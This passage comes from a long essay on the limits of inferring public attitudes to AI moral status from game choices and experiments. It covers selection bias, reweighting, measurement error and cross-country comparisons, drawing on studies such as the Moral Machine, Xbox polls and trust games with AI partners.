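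Standing close to the victim made no significant difference to people's choices. In imaginary dilemmas, by contrast, people usually approve of flipping a switch that kills one person to save five, but not of pushing that person to their death. Colman and colleagues describe a similar result from the experiments with the orphanage. Participants judged it less acceptable to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat than to click a switch, yet they were not significantly less likely to do it. It is hard to prove that an effect is absent, and a mild shock is much less serious than a killing. Even so, features of a scene that strongly influence people's opinions may influence their behaviour much less, possibly including the features that make an android sympathetic.

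After the volunteers had received their shocks, participants faced the same choice a second time. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), covered 438 participants and reported that 35 per cent switched. Bostyn writes in his essay that a person's first decision did not predict their second.

This is compatible with two-thirds of people making the same choice twice. Suppose 77 per cent of people take the more popular option each time, and the two choices are unrelated. By chance, 59 per cent would take the popular option twice (0.77 × 0.77) and 5 per cent would take the unpopular one twice (0.23 × 0.23). About 65 per cent would therefore appear consistent without having any stable preference. Similarly, a high rate of repeated choices in a game, such as players saving the same character in two instalments,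 is weak evidence of a stable attitude when nearly everybody makes that choice.

The participants' explanations were also more varied than the two options allowed. Some thought being shocked alone was worse, since the pair at least had each other. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left it to fate. From button presses alone, these people would have been classed as either caring or not caring about the greater number.

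### Answers from four or five years earlier

Hypothetical answers can retain some predictive power for years. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. In the new dilemmas, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses instead of imaginary people. Participants made choices in 15 scenarios that varied the number of bonuses on each track, knowing that one scenario would count for real. The person whose decision counted kept their own dollar whatever they chose.

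People who had always chosen to minimise deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely than others to minimise lost payments every time in this one, after Dickinson adjusted for age, sex and several other characteristics. People who had earlier failed to pull the lever when pulling it would obviously have reduced the harm were 18 points more likely to do so again. The second estimate is based on few participants, because only about 5 per cent made such a choice with real money. The evidence of a link between earlier and later choices was weaker for people who pulled the lever when this did not reduce the harm.

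As in the mouse experiment, personality predicted real choices poorly. Traits such as sadism, narcissism and faith in humanity had been related to the same people's hypothetical choices, but mostly did not predict their choices about money in the expected way. Likewise, a questionnaire that correlates with what players do in a game could be unrelated to anything they do outside it.

### The weakness of a single decision

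Part of the problem may be that experimenters, like game developers, often rely on one decision per person. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on a statistical model of moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that hypothetical dilemmas predict moral behaviour "rather mixed" and notes that single questions contain a great deal of measurement error. People misread the situation, hesitate between options or press a button on a whim, and researchers can't average out this noise with only one answer from each person.

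The standard formula for this effect estimates the observed correlation by multiplying the true correlation between two tendencies by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a perfectly reliable measure scores 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true correlation between people's hypothetical and actual willingness to sacrifice is 0.6, and that a single decision has a reliability of 0.3. The ten dilemmas in the mouse experiment had a reliability of 0.86 as a set, so the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.86 × 0.3), or about 0.30. If a single dilemma, also with a reliability of 0.3, were used to predict a single decision, it would be 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.3), or 0.18. A fairly strong correlation can therefore look weak when each person makes only one choice.

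A weak link between players' choices in one game scene and one real decision would therefore show that the scene measures their attitudes to AI badly, not that they have no such attitudes. Studios could improve the measurement with little extra effort by combining each player's first choices across many scenes that involve artificial characters, though this would not remove any bias the scenes share.

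### Robots that ask to stay on

People sometimes hold back from harming machines in the physical world. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Aike Horstmann and colleagues, 2018), 85 people spent time with a small humanoid robot called Nao and could then switch it off. The robot pleaded with 43 of them to leave it on and said it was afraid. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, and many of the others took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no plea.

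The situation resembles Chloe's request in *Detroit*, in that a machine asks for something and the person loses little by agreeing. But only 30 per cent of people did what the robot wanted, while the large majority of players let Chloe go. The comparison can't show why the results differ, because the game presents its androids as having feelings and players have known Chloe for much longer.

People may leave the robot on without believing that it has moral status. The most common reason they gave was that the robot had said it did not want to be switched off, but some were surprised by the plea or worried about doing something wrong. People hesitated longest when the robot objected after behaving in a purely businesslike way. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed, in which case their hesitation was partly a sign of confusion.

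In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to hit a small toy robot with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer. This link was stronger when the robot was introduced with a story about itself. A few sentences of fiction can therefore affect how people treat a physical object, although hesitating to hit a robot is a much weaker response than refusing to hit it.

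*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that reluctance to harm an AI need not depend on a belief that it is sentient. When asked why they would not harm an AI, many people answered that it was "just wrong" or that it would show bad character. The paper also suggests that people could regard an AI as sentient and still give it little moral weight, as many do with animals. Some people accept that pigs feel pain and still eat them, so an opinion can have little effect on behaviour when acting on it is inconvenient.

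### Money games with AI partners

Economists measure concern for others with games in which being fair or cooperative costs real money. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, no matter what the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player who expects their partner to cooperate and still cooperates gives up money for the partner's benefit.

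*Algorithm exploitation* (Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with games of this kind. Participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated less with the AI, exploiting the cooperation they expected from it. The most likely reason is that they felt they owed the AI less, since distrust can't easily explain the difference.

What happens to the AI partner's money may explain why that finding differs from games in which most players are generous to androids. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis found that more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines differed greatly in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about it. They then varied both in an experiment with 1,198 people. People treated a machine much more generously when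 they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that no human would.

Much of the apparent generosity to machines in such games may therefore be generosity to people. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a person who keeps all the money instead of sharing it with an AI hasn't shown that they would let it suffer. A machine without needs loses nothing when it goes unpaid, whereas a human may need the money for rent.

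### What would count as a real stake for an AI

An experimenter who shocks a mouse knows that the shock hurts, but one who deletes an AI's memory, insults it or switches it off, exactly as announced, may still not know whether anyone has been harmed. The act and what the participant gives up can both be real while the harm is in dispute.

Researchers who study AI welfare already face this difficulty. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes experiments that subjected a language model to harsh criticism and demeaning language. There was no standard for how much of this is tolerable, so the researchers ran pilot tests to choose a level. They also acknowledge that a task that seems harmless to humans might distress the system. For *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent pain, researchers altered the models' internal activity and committed to using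 the weakest intervention with a measurable effect wherever possible. They decided against debriefing the models, partly because this could expose new copies to the same material for uncertain benefit. Both teams took these precautions because harm was possible, without claiming to know that it occurred.

The same uncertainty would affect an experiment in which members of the public pay to spare an AI. Suppose each participant works with an AI assistant for a week and learns, truthfully, that the researchers will erase its record of their conversations unless the participant gives up part of a ten-dollar fee. The researchers randomly assign each person a price. If 80 per cent save the record when it is free, 40 per cent when it costs one dollar and 10 per cent when it costs five, the results show how quickly people become less willing to save it as the price rises. A game usually provides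 only the first figure, the share of people who spare the AI when doing so is free.

Even a full set of prices would not show why people pay. If people help when *p* × *w* (the chance that the AI can feel, times how much its feelings matter to them) exceeds the cost, someone who pays up to two dollars has a *p* × *w* of 2. They might be certain that the assistant feels and care only a little (1 × 2), or doubt it strongly and care a great deal (0.05 × 40). The experimenters would have to ask about *p* separately. Because people will also pay to keep things they find useful or have grown used to, the experimenters would need a comparison group who could pay to save something that nobody thinks can feel, such as a week of their own notes. Even then, some participants might pay only because they don't want to be the kind of person who erases a companion to save a dollar.

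## Who answers, and why large numbers do not correct for it

A player who sincerely frees an android, and would do so even if it meant a real sacrifice, reveals only one person's attitude. To learn about the public from players' choices, we need to know how people who play such games differ from people who don't. If the two groups feel differently about AI, players' choices will misrepresent public attitudes. This error is called selection bias, and collecting more choices from the same kinds of players will not reduce it.

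### From the public to a data point

Members of the public appear in a game's statistics only if they own a suitable device, buy the game, reach the scene and are online. For their opinions to be recorded as well as their choices, they also have to answer the developer's questions.

Polls on the Xbox console before the 2012 American presidential election give some idea of who uses such a device. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) report in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* that men made up 93 per cent of respondents but 47 per cent of voters, and people under 30 made up 65 per cent of respondents but 19 per cent of voters. These figures are old, and they describe people who answered political polls on a console rather than everyone who owned one. Today's players may well be more mixed.

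People who buy a game about androids probably like stories about androids. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that American adults who read or watched more about AI tended to express more moral concern for it. Buyers may therefore be more sympathetic to AI than the public before they start playing.

Many buyers never reach a game's late scenes. Gamereactor's *A clear majority of Resident Evil Requiem buyers actually finished the game* gives completion rates of 70 per cent on the PC store Steam and 67 per cent on PlayStation 5, but only about 20 per cent for some very popular role-playing games. People who dislike a story about sympathetic machines are presumably more likely to give up on it. The exclusion of offline players probably matters less, though those who disconnect to protect their privacy may have unusual views on technology.

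Telemetry has an advantage over questionnaires at the last stage, because it records every connected player who reaches the scene, whether or not they want to give an opinion. Chloe's questionnaire loses players who free her before answering. Gelman, Goel and colleagues report in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, a further analysis of the Xbox polls, that the polls came without an invitation or a permanent link, so people had to find them on the console's home page every day. For *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, the publisher Electronic Arts emailed adult players of one of its games and linked their answers to their play data. A studio with such linked data could check whether the players who answered had made the same choices as those who ignored the email.

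Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether androids deserve freedom, and supporters are 10 per cent more likely than opponents to get through each of the five stages. Supporters are then 1.1⁵, or 1.61, times as likely as opponents to end up in the data, which will show 62 per cent in favour. The differences can also cancel out, as when supporters are more likely to buy the game but less likely to finish it. Readers can't tell from the final percentage whether the differences have multiplied or cancelled out.

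### Why a million players can be worth 154 people

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for the Republican candidate, Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang and colleagues explain that the magazine had mostly polled car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers, who were less likely than other Americans to support Roosevelt. George Gallup and other pollsters predicted the result reasonably well from much smaller but representative samples.

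Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average in the data minus the average in the population. The share of the population that answers is f. The standard deviation of opinion is σ, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split. The correlation between answering and holding the opinion, across the whole population, is ρ. It is positive if supporters are more likely than opponents to answer, and zero if both are equally likely. The formula assumes that the recorded answers are true, so it excludes any error from role-play or a badly worded option.

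Suppose that 1 million out of 260 million adults play a game and choose whether to free an android. Suppose also that the public is evenly split, every player chooses according to their opinion, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 1/260, (1 − f)/f is 259, and the square root of 259 is about 16.1. The error is 0.005 × 16.1 × 0.5, or about 0.04. The game's statistics therefore show 54 per cent in favour of freeing the android when the true figure is 50 per cent.

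Even a correlation of 0.005 greatly biases the result when so few people answer. In this example, 540,000 of the 130 million supporters and 460,000 of the 130 million opponents played the game. That is about 42 in every 10,000 supporters and 35 in every 10,000 opponents, a difference too small to notice in everyday life.

Meng also calculates an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would typically have the same error. It is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), which here is 1 / (259 × 0.000025), or about 154 people. The usual formula would give a million answers a margin of error of 0.1 points, but the actual error would be 40 times as large. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets make people more confident in wrong estimates.

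The next table uses the same evenly split public and million players, but varies how much more likely supporters are than opponents to appear in the data.

| Supporters are more likely to be in the data by | Share in favour, according to the data | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 0.2 points | about 40,000 people |
| 5% | 51.2% | 1.2 points | about 1,700 people |
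| 17.5% (the example above) | 54.0% | 4.0 points | about 154 people |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 25 people |
| 100% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 9 people |

Real surveys have had errors as large as the one in the last row. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, making it no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people gave an estimate close to the official figure.

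The value of 0.005 is also realistic for at least one survey. Meng compared a large academic survey of voters in 2016 with the results in each state. The correlation between voting for Trump and answering the survey averaged about −0.005, so Trump's supporters were slightly under-represented. For Clinton's supporters, it was close to zero. The same respondents can therefore be a good sample for one question and a poor one for another, so a game whose players reflect public opinion on childcare might still mislead about public opinion on AI.

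No one has published the correlation between playing a game about androids and attitudes to AI. It could be smaller than 0.005. But people buy such a game partly because of its subject, so opinions on that subject can more easily affect who ends up in the data.

A bigger audience of the same kind would not reduce the error. If a sequel sold four times as many copies to the same mix of people, its statistics would still show 54 per cent. In Meng's formula, √((1 − f)/f) would fall by half, but ρ would double, because the gap between the rates at which supporters and opponents play would grow from about 6 in every 10,000 adults to about 25. The error would shrink only if the game began to reach the kinds of people who had previously stayed away.

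A studio also cannot calculate ρ from its own data, because the data include only people who answered. Meng could calculate it for Trump voters because the election revealed the true total, and the vaccine researchers could because they had official records. No comparable record exists for opinions on AI moral status.

### How the Xbox polls became accurate

Even so, a very skewed sample of gamers once produced an accurate forecast after adjustment. During the 45 days before the 2012 election, 345,858 people answered the Xbox polls, many of them several times. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election. Wang and colleagues then used poststratification, reweighting the sample so that its groups matched their shares of the population. Their adjusted estimate on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share of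 the two-party vote, which was about 52 per cent.

The method has four steps.

1. Record what kind of person each respondent is. The first time people took part, the poll asked for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in 2008.
2. Divide the population into cells, one for each combination of answers. The Xbox polls had 176,256 cells. One of them, for example, was for white male college graduates aged 30 to 44 in California who were moderate Democrats and had voted for Obama.
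3. Estimate opinion in each cell. Many cells had few respondents or none, so Wang and colleagues used multilevel regression, a statistical model that fills in a sparse cell partly from similar cells with more people in them.
4. Weight each cell by its share of the electorate and add up the results. The shares came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

The adjusted estimates were accurate even for groups that rarely use an Xbox. They put Obama's share among women aged 65 and over at 49.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent in the 2012 exit poll.

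Suppose 90 per cent of the players of a game about androids are under 40. Of these younger players, 80 per cent free the android, compared with 50 per cent of the older ones, so the raw total is 77 per cent. If under-40s make up 40 per cent of all adults, weighting by age changes the total to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50, or 62 per cent.

### What reweighting needs in order to work

The adjusted figure of 62 per cent is right only if players of each age resemble other adults of that age. More generally, Gelman and colleagues say that participants in each cell must be similar enough to non-participants to represent them. If 80 per cent of all younger adults would free the android but only 30 per cent of all older adults would, the true total is 50 per cent. Reweighting by age would then reduce the error from 27 points to 12.

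Adding more characteristics makes the condition more plausible, provided they are related to the opinion in question. When the Xbox polls were adjusted for demographics alone, Obama's support seemed to drop by six points in the four days after his first debate with Romney. Much of this drop occurred because Democrats had become less likely to answer. When Gelman and colleagues also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote, the drop was only two to three points. Averaged over the whole campaign, the extra variables changed the estimate of Obama's support by just one point, so adjusting for demographics alone was still useful, but it was misleading about how opinion was changing.

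A game's statistics could show similar phantom swings. If a discount or a news story about chatbots attracted a different kind of buyer, the share of players who free an android could rise or fall without anyone changing their mind.

Meng shows that uneven weights also increase the error from whatever correlation remains between answering and opinion. To balance the sexes in a sample that is 93 per cent male, each woman has to count about 15 times as much as each man. With weights this uneven, the same remaining correlation would cause about twice as much error as with equal weights.

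The Xbox researchers knew how their respondents had voted four years earlier, which is about the best background information for predicting a vote. They also had exit polls showing how common each kind of voter was, and an election result to check their estimates against. Quantic Dream has no such information about the people who answered Chloe's questionnaire. Even if it had asked for age and sex, it would have had no predictor as strong as a past vote.

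A studio could try to create a substitute by asking players whether they think AI could ever be sentient, putting the same question to a representative sample of the public, and reweighting the players to match. This would work well if that belief accounted for most of the difference between players and everyone else. But the studio would need a good survey of the public before it could use its game data, and it could ask about moral status in the same survey. The game would then be useful only for what its scenes can add to a direct question.

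### Two samples that disagree about AI

Researchers have compared samples this way in studies of attitudes to AI, though not with players. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, asks American adults about their moral and social views of AI. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave it to two samples. The survey company Ipsos and other panels supplied 1,099 people, chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. Another 1,510 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers used its "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race and political affiliation.

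The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82 per cent of the questions, even after weighting to the census.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The gap in moral concern is more than 11 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. If the Ipsos figure on the proposed ban is exactly right, the estimate from the 1,510 people on Prolific was about as accurate as one from a typical random sample of 28.

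Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much of each gap was due to measured differences between the samples, such as age, income, politics and experience with AI. They worked out how strongly each characteristic was related to each attitude, and how large a gap these differences would produce by themselves. For moral concern, the measured characteristics explained 4.3 per cent of the gap, or about 0.02 of the 0.43 points. The rest came from something their model did not include.

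On several other scales, adjusting for these characteristics widens the gap between the samples. When asked how people should treat sentient AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79. Given their measured characteristics, including their politics and greater experience with AI, the Prolific respondents would be expected to score higher than the Ipsos respondents, so adjustment increases the gap from 0.19 to about 0.42. Adjustment also widens the gap on questions about AI's mental capacities, activism on behalf of sentient AI, and the threat from AI.

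This is a serious problem for attempts to make a sample of players representative by reweighting it. If players differ from the public in the same way as Prolific users do, adjusting for age, sex, income, politics and familiarity with AI would make the result look more trustworthy but leave nearly all of the gap in moral concern.

The comparison also gives a reason not to guess the direction of the bias. People in the Prolific sample had seen more material about AI, which is usually associated with more moral concern, yet they expressed less concern overall. So people who buy a game about androids may not be more sympathetic to AI than the public, even if they have read and watched a lot about it.

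Neither sample consists of gamers, so the survey can't show how far players' attitudes are from the public's. It also can't establish that the Ipsos figures are correct. The Ipsos sample matches the census more closely, which is a good reason to prefer it, but its members also chose to join survey panels, and matching the census on six characteristics doesn't guarantee a match on attitudes to AI. The unexplained gap might partly reflect how carefully each group reads the questions. But the results show that two samples with almost the same mix of ages and sexes can differ by nine points on a proposed law on AI.

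### Who used the Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine also selected themselves. Awad and colleagues have demographic information for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million, because questions about personal background were optional. Of those who answered, only 27 per cent were women, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues checked whether this mattered by reweighting their American respondents to match the population on sex, age, income and education. All the preferences kept the same direction and the same ranking by size, except the weak preference between saving passengers and saving pedestrians. The shortage of women and older people therefore doesn't seem to explain the main results, such as the preference for saving the young. People who answered the demographic questions also had broadly the same preferences as visitors in general.

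This check can detect only some kinds of selection bias. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion had little effect on visitors' answers, so reweighting by them will barely change the results, even if the sample is badly skewed in some other way. For instance, people who enjoy weighing up numbers of lives might be more likely to finish a session and send the link to like-minded friends, and reweighting by age and income would not correct for that.

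Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society prefers. They suggest that their visitors may resemble the technology enthusiasts who will be among the first to use driverless cars. If so, the sample is more useful to a company studying what its early customers will accept than to a government writing rules for every road user. Similarly, players of *Detroit* are a good sample for a studio planning a sequel, because the studio hopes to sell it to them.

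### Taking the scene to people who don't play

Researchers could measure the effect of selection directly by showing a game scene to people who would never have bought the game. They would need a panel whose members usually respond, such as the RAND American Life Panel. Gelman and colleagues write that it pays members two dollars for each completed interview and that about 80 per cent of them respond.

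Suppose researchers gave the same ten-minute scene, with an android new to everyone, to members of such a panel and to a random selection of a game's existing players. If 80 per cent of the players freed the android and 60 per cent of the panel did, the game's audience would differ from the public by roughly 20 points on that choice. Some of the difference might come from experience with games, because regular players have learned that kindness to a stranger is often rewarded later in the story. The researchers could test for this by adding a second scene in which the stranger asking for help is human.

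## Whether the results carry across countries

Suppose 80 per cent of players in one country free an android, compared with 65 per cent in another. The percentages alone can't show why. People in the first country may care more about artificial minds. The game may have reached different kinds of people, perhaps students in one country and well-paid professionals in the other. Or the scene may mean something different in each place, so that the same choice expresses different attitudes.

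### When the same answer means different things

A measure has measurement invariance if the same answer reflects the same attitude in every group. To test this for the android scene, a researcher would use other evidence to find people in both countries who care equally about AI, then check whether they are equally likely to free the android.

Suppose half of the players in each of two countries care about AI, and 90 per cent of those players free the android. In the first country, the scene reminds the other half of a freedom struggle they learned about at school, and 70 per cent of them free it too. In the second country, the scene has no such associations, and only 40 per cent of the other half free the android. Overall, 80 per cent of players free it in the first country and 65 per cent in the second, although concern for AI is equally common in both.

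Even a careful translation doesn't guarantee that a question measures the same thing in every country. Before adding questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about its draft questions. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, and that some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup listed common uses and named tools familiar in each country. A question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried also failed, because many felt both. Gallup replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling.

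People in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares agreement with eight statements about AI in more than 30 countries. Agreement is very high in Indonesia and China and consistently among the lowest in Japan. The statements cover nervousness about AI as well as excitement, so part of this pattern may reflect how readily people agree rather than what they think about AI.

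### The Moral Machine's three clusters

The Moral Machine, a website with dilemmas about self-driving cars, is the largest test of whether people around the world respond similarly to the same moral choices. Awad and colleagues identified visitors' countries from their IP addresses and calculated nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then grouped countries with similar preferences into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

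The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference than others for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for saving people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

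Countries differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. In nearly every country, for example, participants preferred to save women. Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference to show how far a country was from the international average, so a country with a low score for saving the young may still favour them.

Some of the differences correlated with national statistics. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured saving people of high status. Those from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Visitors from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving more lives. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women had better health and survival prospects. These correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. Awad and colleagues regard them as support for the site's validity,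 since random clicking would not correlate with independent statistics.

The correlations are good evidence that the site measured something real, but it may not have measured differences between whole populations. In a very unequal country, people with the time and internet access to play may be much better off than most others there, and may favour executives for that reason. Awad and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the correlations, and they acknowledge that their samples may not match each country's population.

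Translation doesn't seem to explain the clusters, because the same ones emerged among visitors who relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions. Language may still have affected who took part. The site was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi or Indonesian, so many people in India and Indonesia could take part only if they read another language or could manage with the pictures.

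### Dilemmas with recruited participants

Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting participants instead of waiting for visitors. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) recruited participants through laboratories in 45 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in every country were more willing to sacrifice one person for several by flipping a switch than by pushing that person off a footbridge.

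Bago and colleagues also separated two features of such cases: whether the harm takes personal force, such as a push, and whether it is intended. Personal force mattered in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In Western countries, its effect also depended on whether the harm was intended, but the evidence for this elsewhere was inconclusive and varied with which participants the researchers excluded. They found no strong link between individualism and people's judgements, whereas the Moral Machine study did. The two results can both be right because the dilemmas are different, and a national trait that predicts answers to one set of dilemmas may not predict answers to another.

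Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and also found the same pattern in every country, though its strength varied widely. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* summarises the research as showing that people in different countries rank the dilemmas in the same order, but that sacrifice is less acceptable overall in Eastern than in Western countries.

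If this carries over to AI, comparisons between scenes are more likely to hold in other countries than the percentage for any one scene. For example, people in many countries might be more reluctant to sacrifice a robot with feelings than one without, even if the share who would sacrifice either robot varied greatly from country to country.

None of these studies shows what entire populations think, but representative research on a similar scale is possible. *Homo cooperans* (2026) used globally representative data from 101,123 people in 125 countries, who played a cooperation game for money. About two-thirds cooperated. The game tested cooperation between people, but a similar study could randomly assign some participants an AI partner.

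### AI partners in Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments in which people exploited cooperative AI partners. Each person played one game for money, with either a human or an AI.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. A trusted second player can give both players 70 points or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't be the reason for a selfish choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses without knowing what the other will do.

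| Share who cooperated | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, human partner | 66% | 75% |
| Trust game, second player, AI partner | 56% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, human partner | 41% | 49% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, AI partner | 42% | 36% |

In the trust game, Americans were 41 points less cooperative with an AI than with a human, while the gap in Japan was 10 points. This difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The gap was also larger among Americans in the prisoner's dilemma, but there the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt, rating it 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

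This design handles one threat to invariance well. If people in one country are more generous in experiments, and this raises their cooperation with humans and with AI by the same amount, subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect. A survey with questions only about AI doesn't allow this correction.

The results are less conclusive about Japan itself. Karpus and colleagues call exploitation of AI "absent" there, but they calculate that they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. The safer conclusion is that exploitation was weaker in Japan, at least in the trust game.

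The translation may also have contributed. The English instructions described the AI as being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as humans are. The Japanese version used the verb *ki ni suru*, which usually means to mind or care about something. Japanese participants may therefore have pictured a partner with slightly more of an inner life.

Nobody received the AI's earnings, so cooperation did not directly benefit a human. But Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have been more likely to imagine that a human benefited, or more concerned about their own reputation. Either could make people generous to an AI they think has no moral status.

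An earlier experiment is also evidence against treating Japan as a special case. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (De Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people in both countries cooperated less with machines than with humans. Giving the machine a virtual face of a particular ethnicity reduced this bias. An android's face could therefore win it more sympathy in some countries than in others, regardless of what people there think about AI.

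### Testing the explanation from animism

Writers often explain Japanese attitudes to robots by animism, the view that everything is alive or has a soul, which they associate with Shinto. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* discusses religion, history and exposure to robots as possible reasons why Asians and Westerners react to them differently.

*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested the religious explanation with 1,802 American and 1,979 Japanese adults. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and judged 13 cases of mistreatment, such as someone repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot. Japanese participants found the mistreatment 0.54 standard deviations less acceptable than American participants did.

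Animism could explain why Japan scores higher than the United States only if it increased concern for robots and Japanese people were more animistic on average. Within Japan, more animistic people did show more concern, by about 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of animism, so animism may help to explain which Japanese people care about robots. But the two countries had almost the same average level of animism (p = 0.63), so on this evidence it explains almost none of the gap between them.

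Ikari and colleagues left questions about divinity in nature out of the test because they considered them too specific to Shinto. Japanese participants might have scored higher on those questions. The remaining questions may also mean different things in the two countries. For example, feeling attached to an old doll could be a religious habit in one and nostalgia in the other. The answers were consistent with one another within each country, but that doesn't establish that the same score means the same thing in both.

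Ikari and colleagues instead attribute the gap mainly to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are central and superior. Americans scored higher on it, and more anthropocentric Americans showed less concern for robots. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference in anthropocentrism accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.54 standard deviations. For Japan, they describe the effect as negative but report a positive coefficient, so it is unclear how the explanation works there. People in the two countries reported nearly identical exposure to robots, which counts against exposure as the main reason for the gap.

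Much of the gap therefore remains unexplained. The survey had no matching questions about mistreating humans, so it can't show whether Japanese participants were stricter about misconduct in general. Ikari and colleagues adjusted for empathy, but someone can disapprove of bad behaviour without feeling much for the victim.

### Surveys on whether AI is conscious

People in Japan do not stand out as especially ready to see minds in chatbots. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most countries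 had only 100 participants, so a percentage for any one of them could be off by ten points.

Across all ten countries, 75 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Participants talked instead about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot grasped their point of view and how fast it replied. The 75 per cent figure may depend heavily on the question, and participants may have taken "conscious" to mean something like "attentive".

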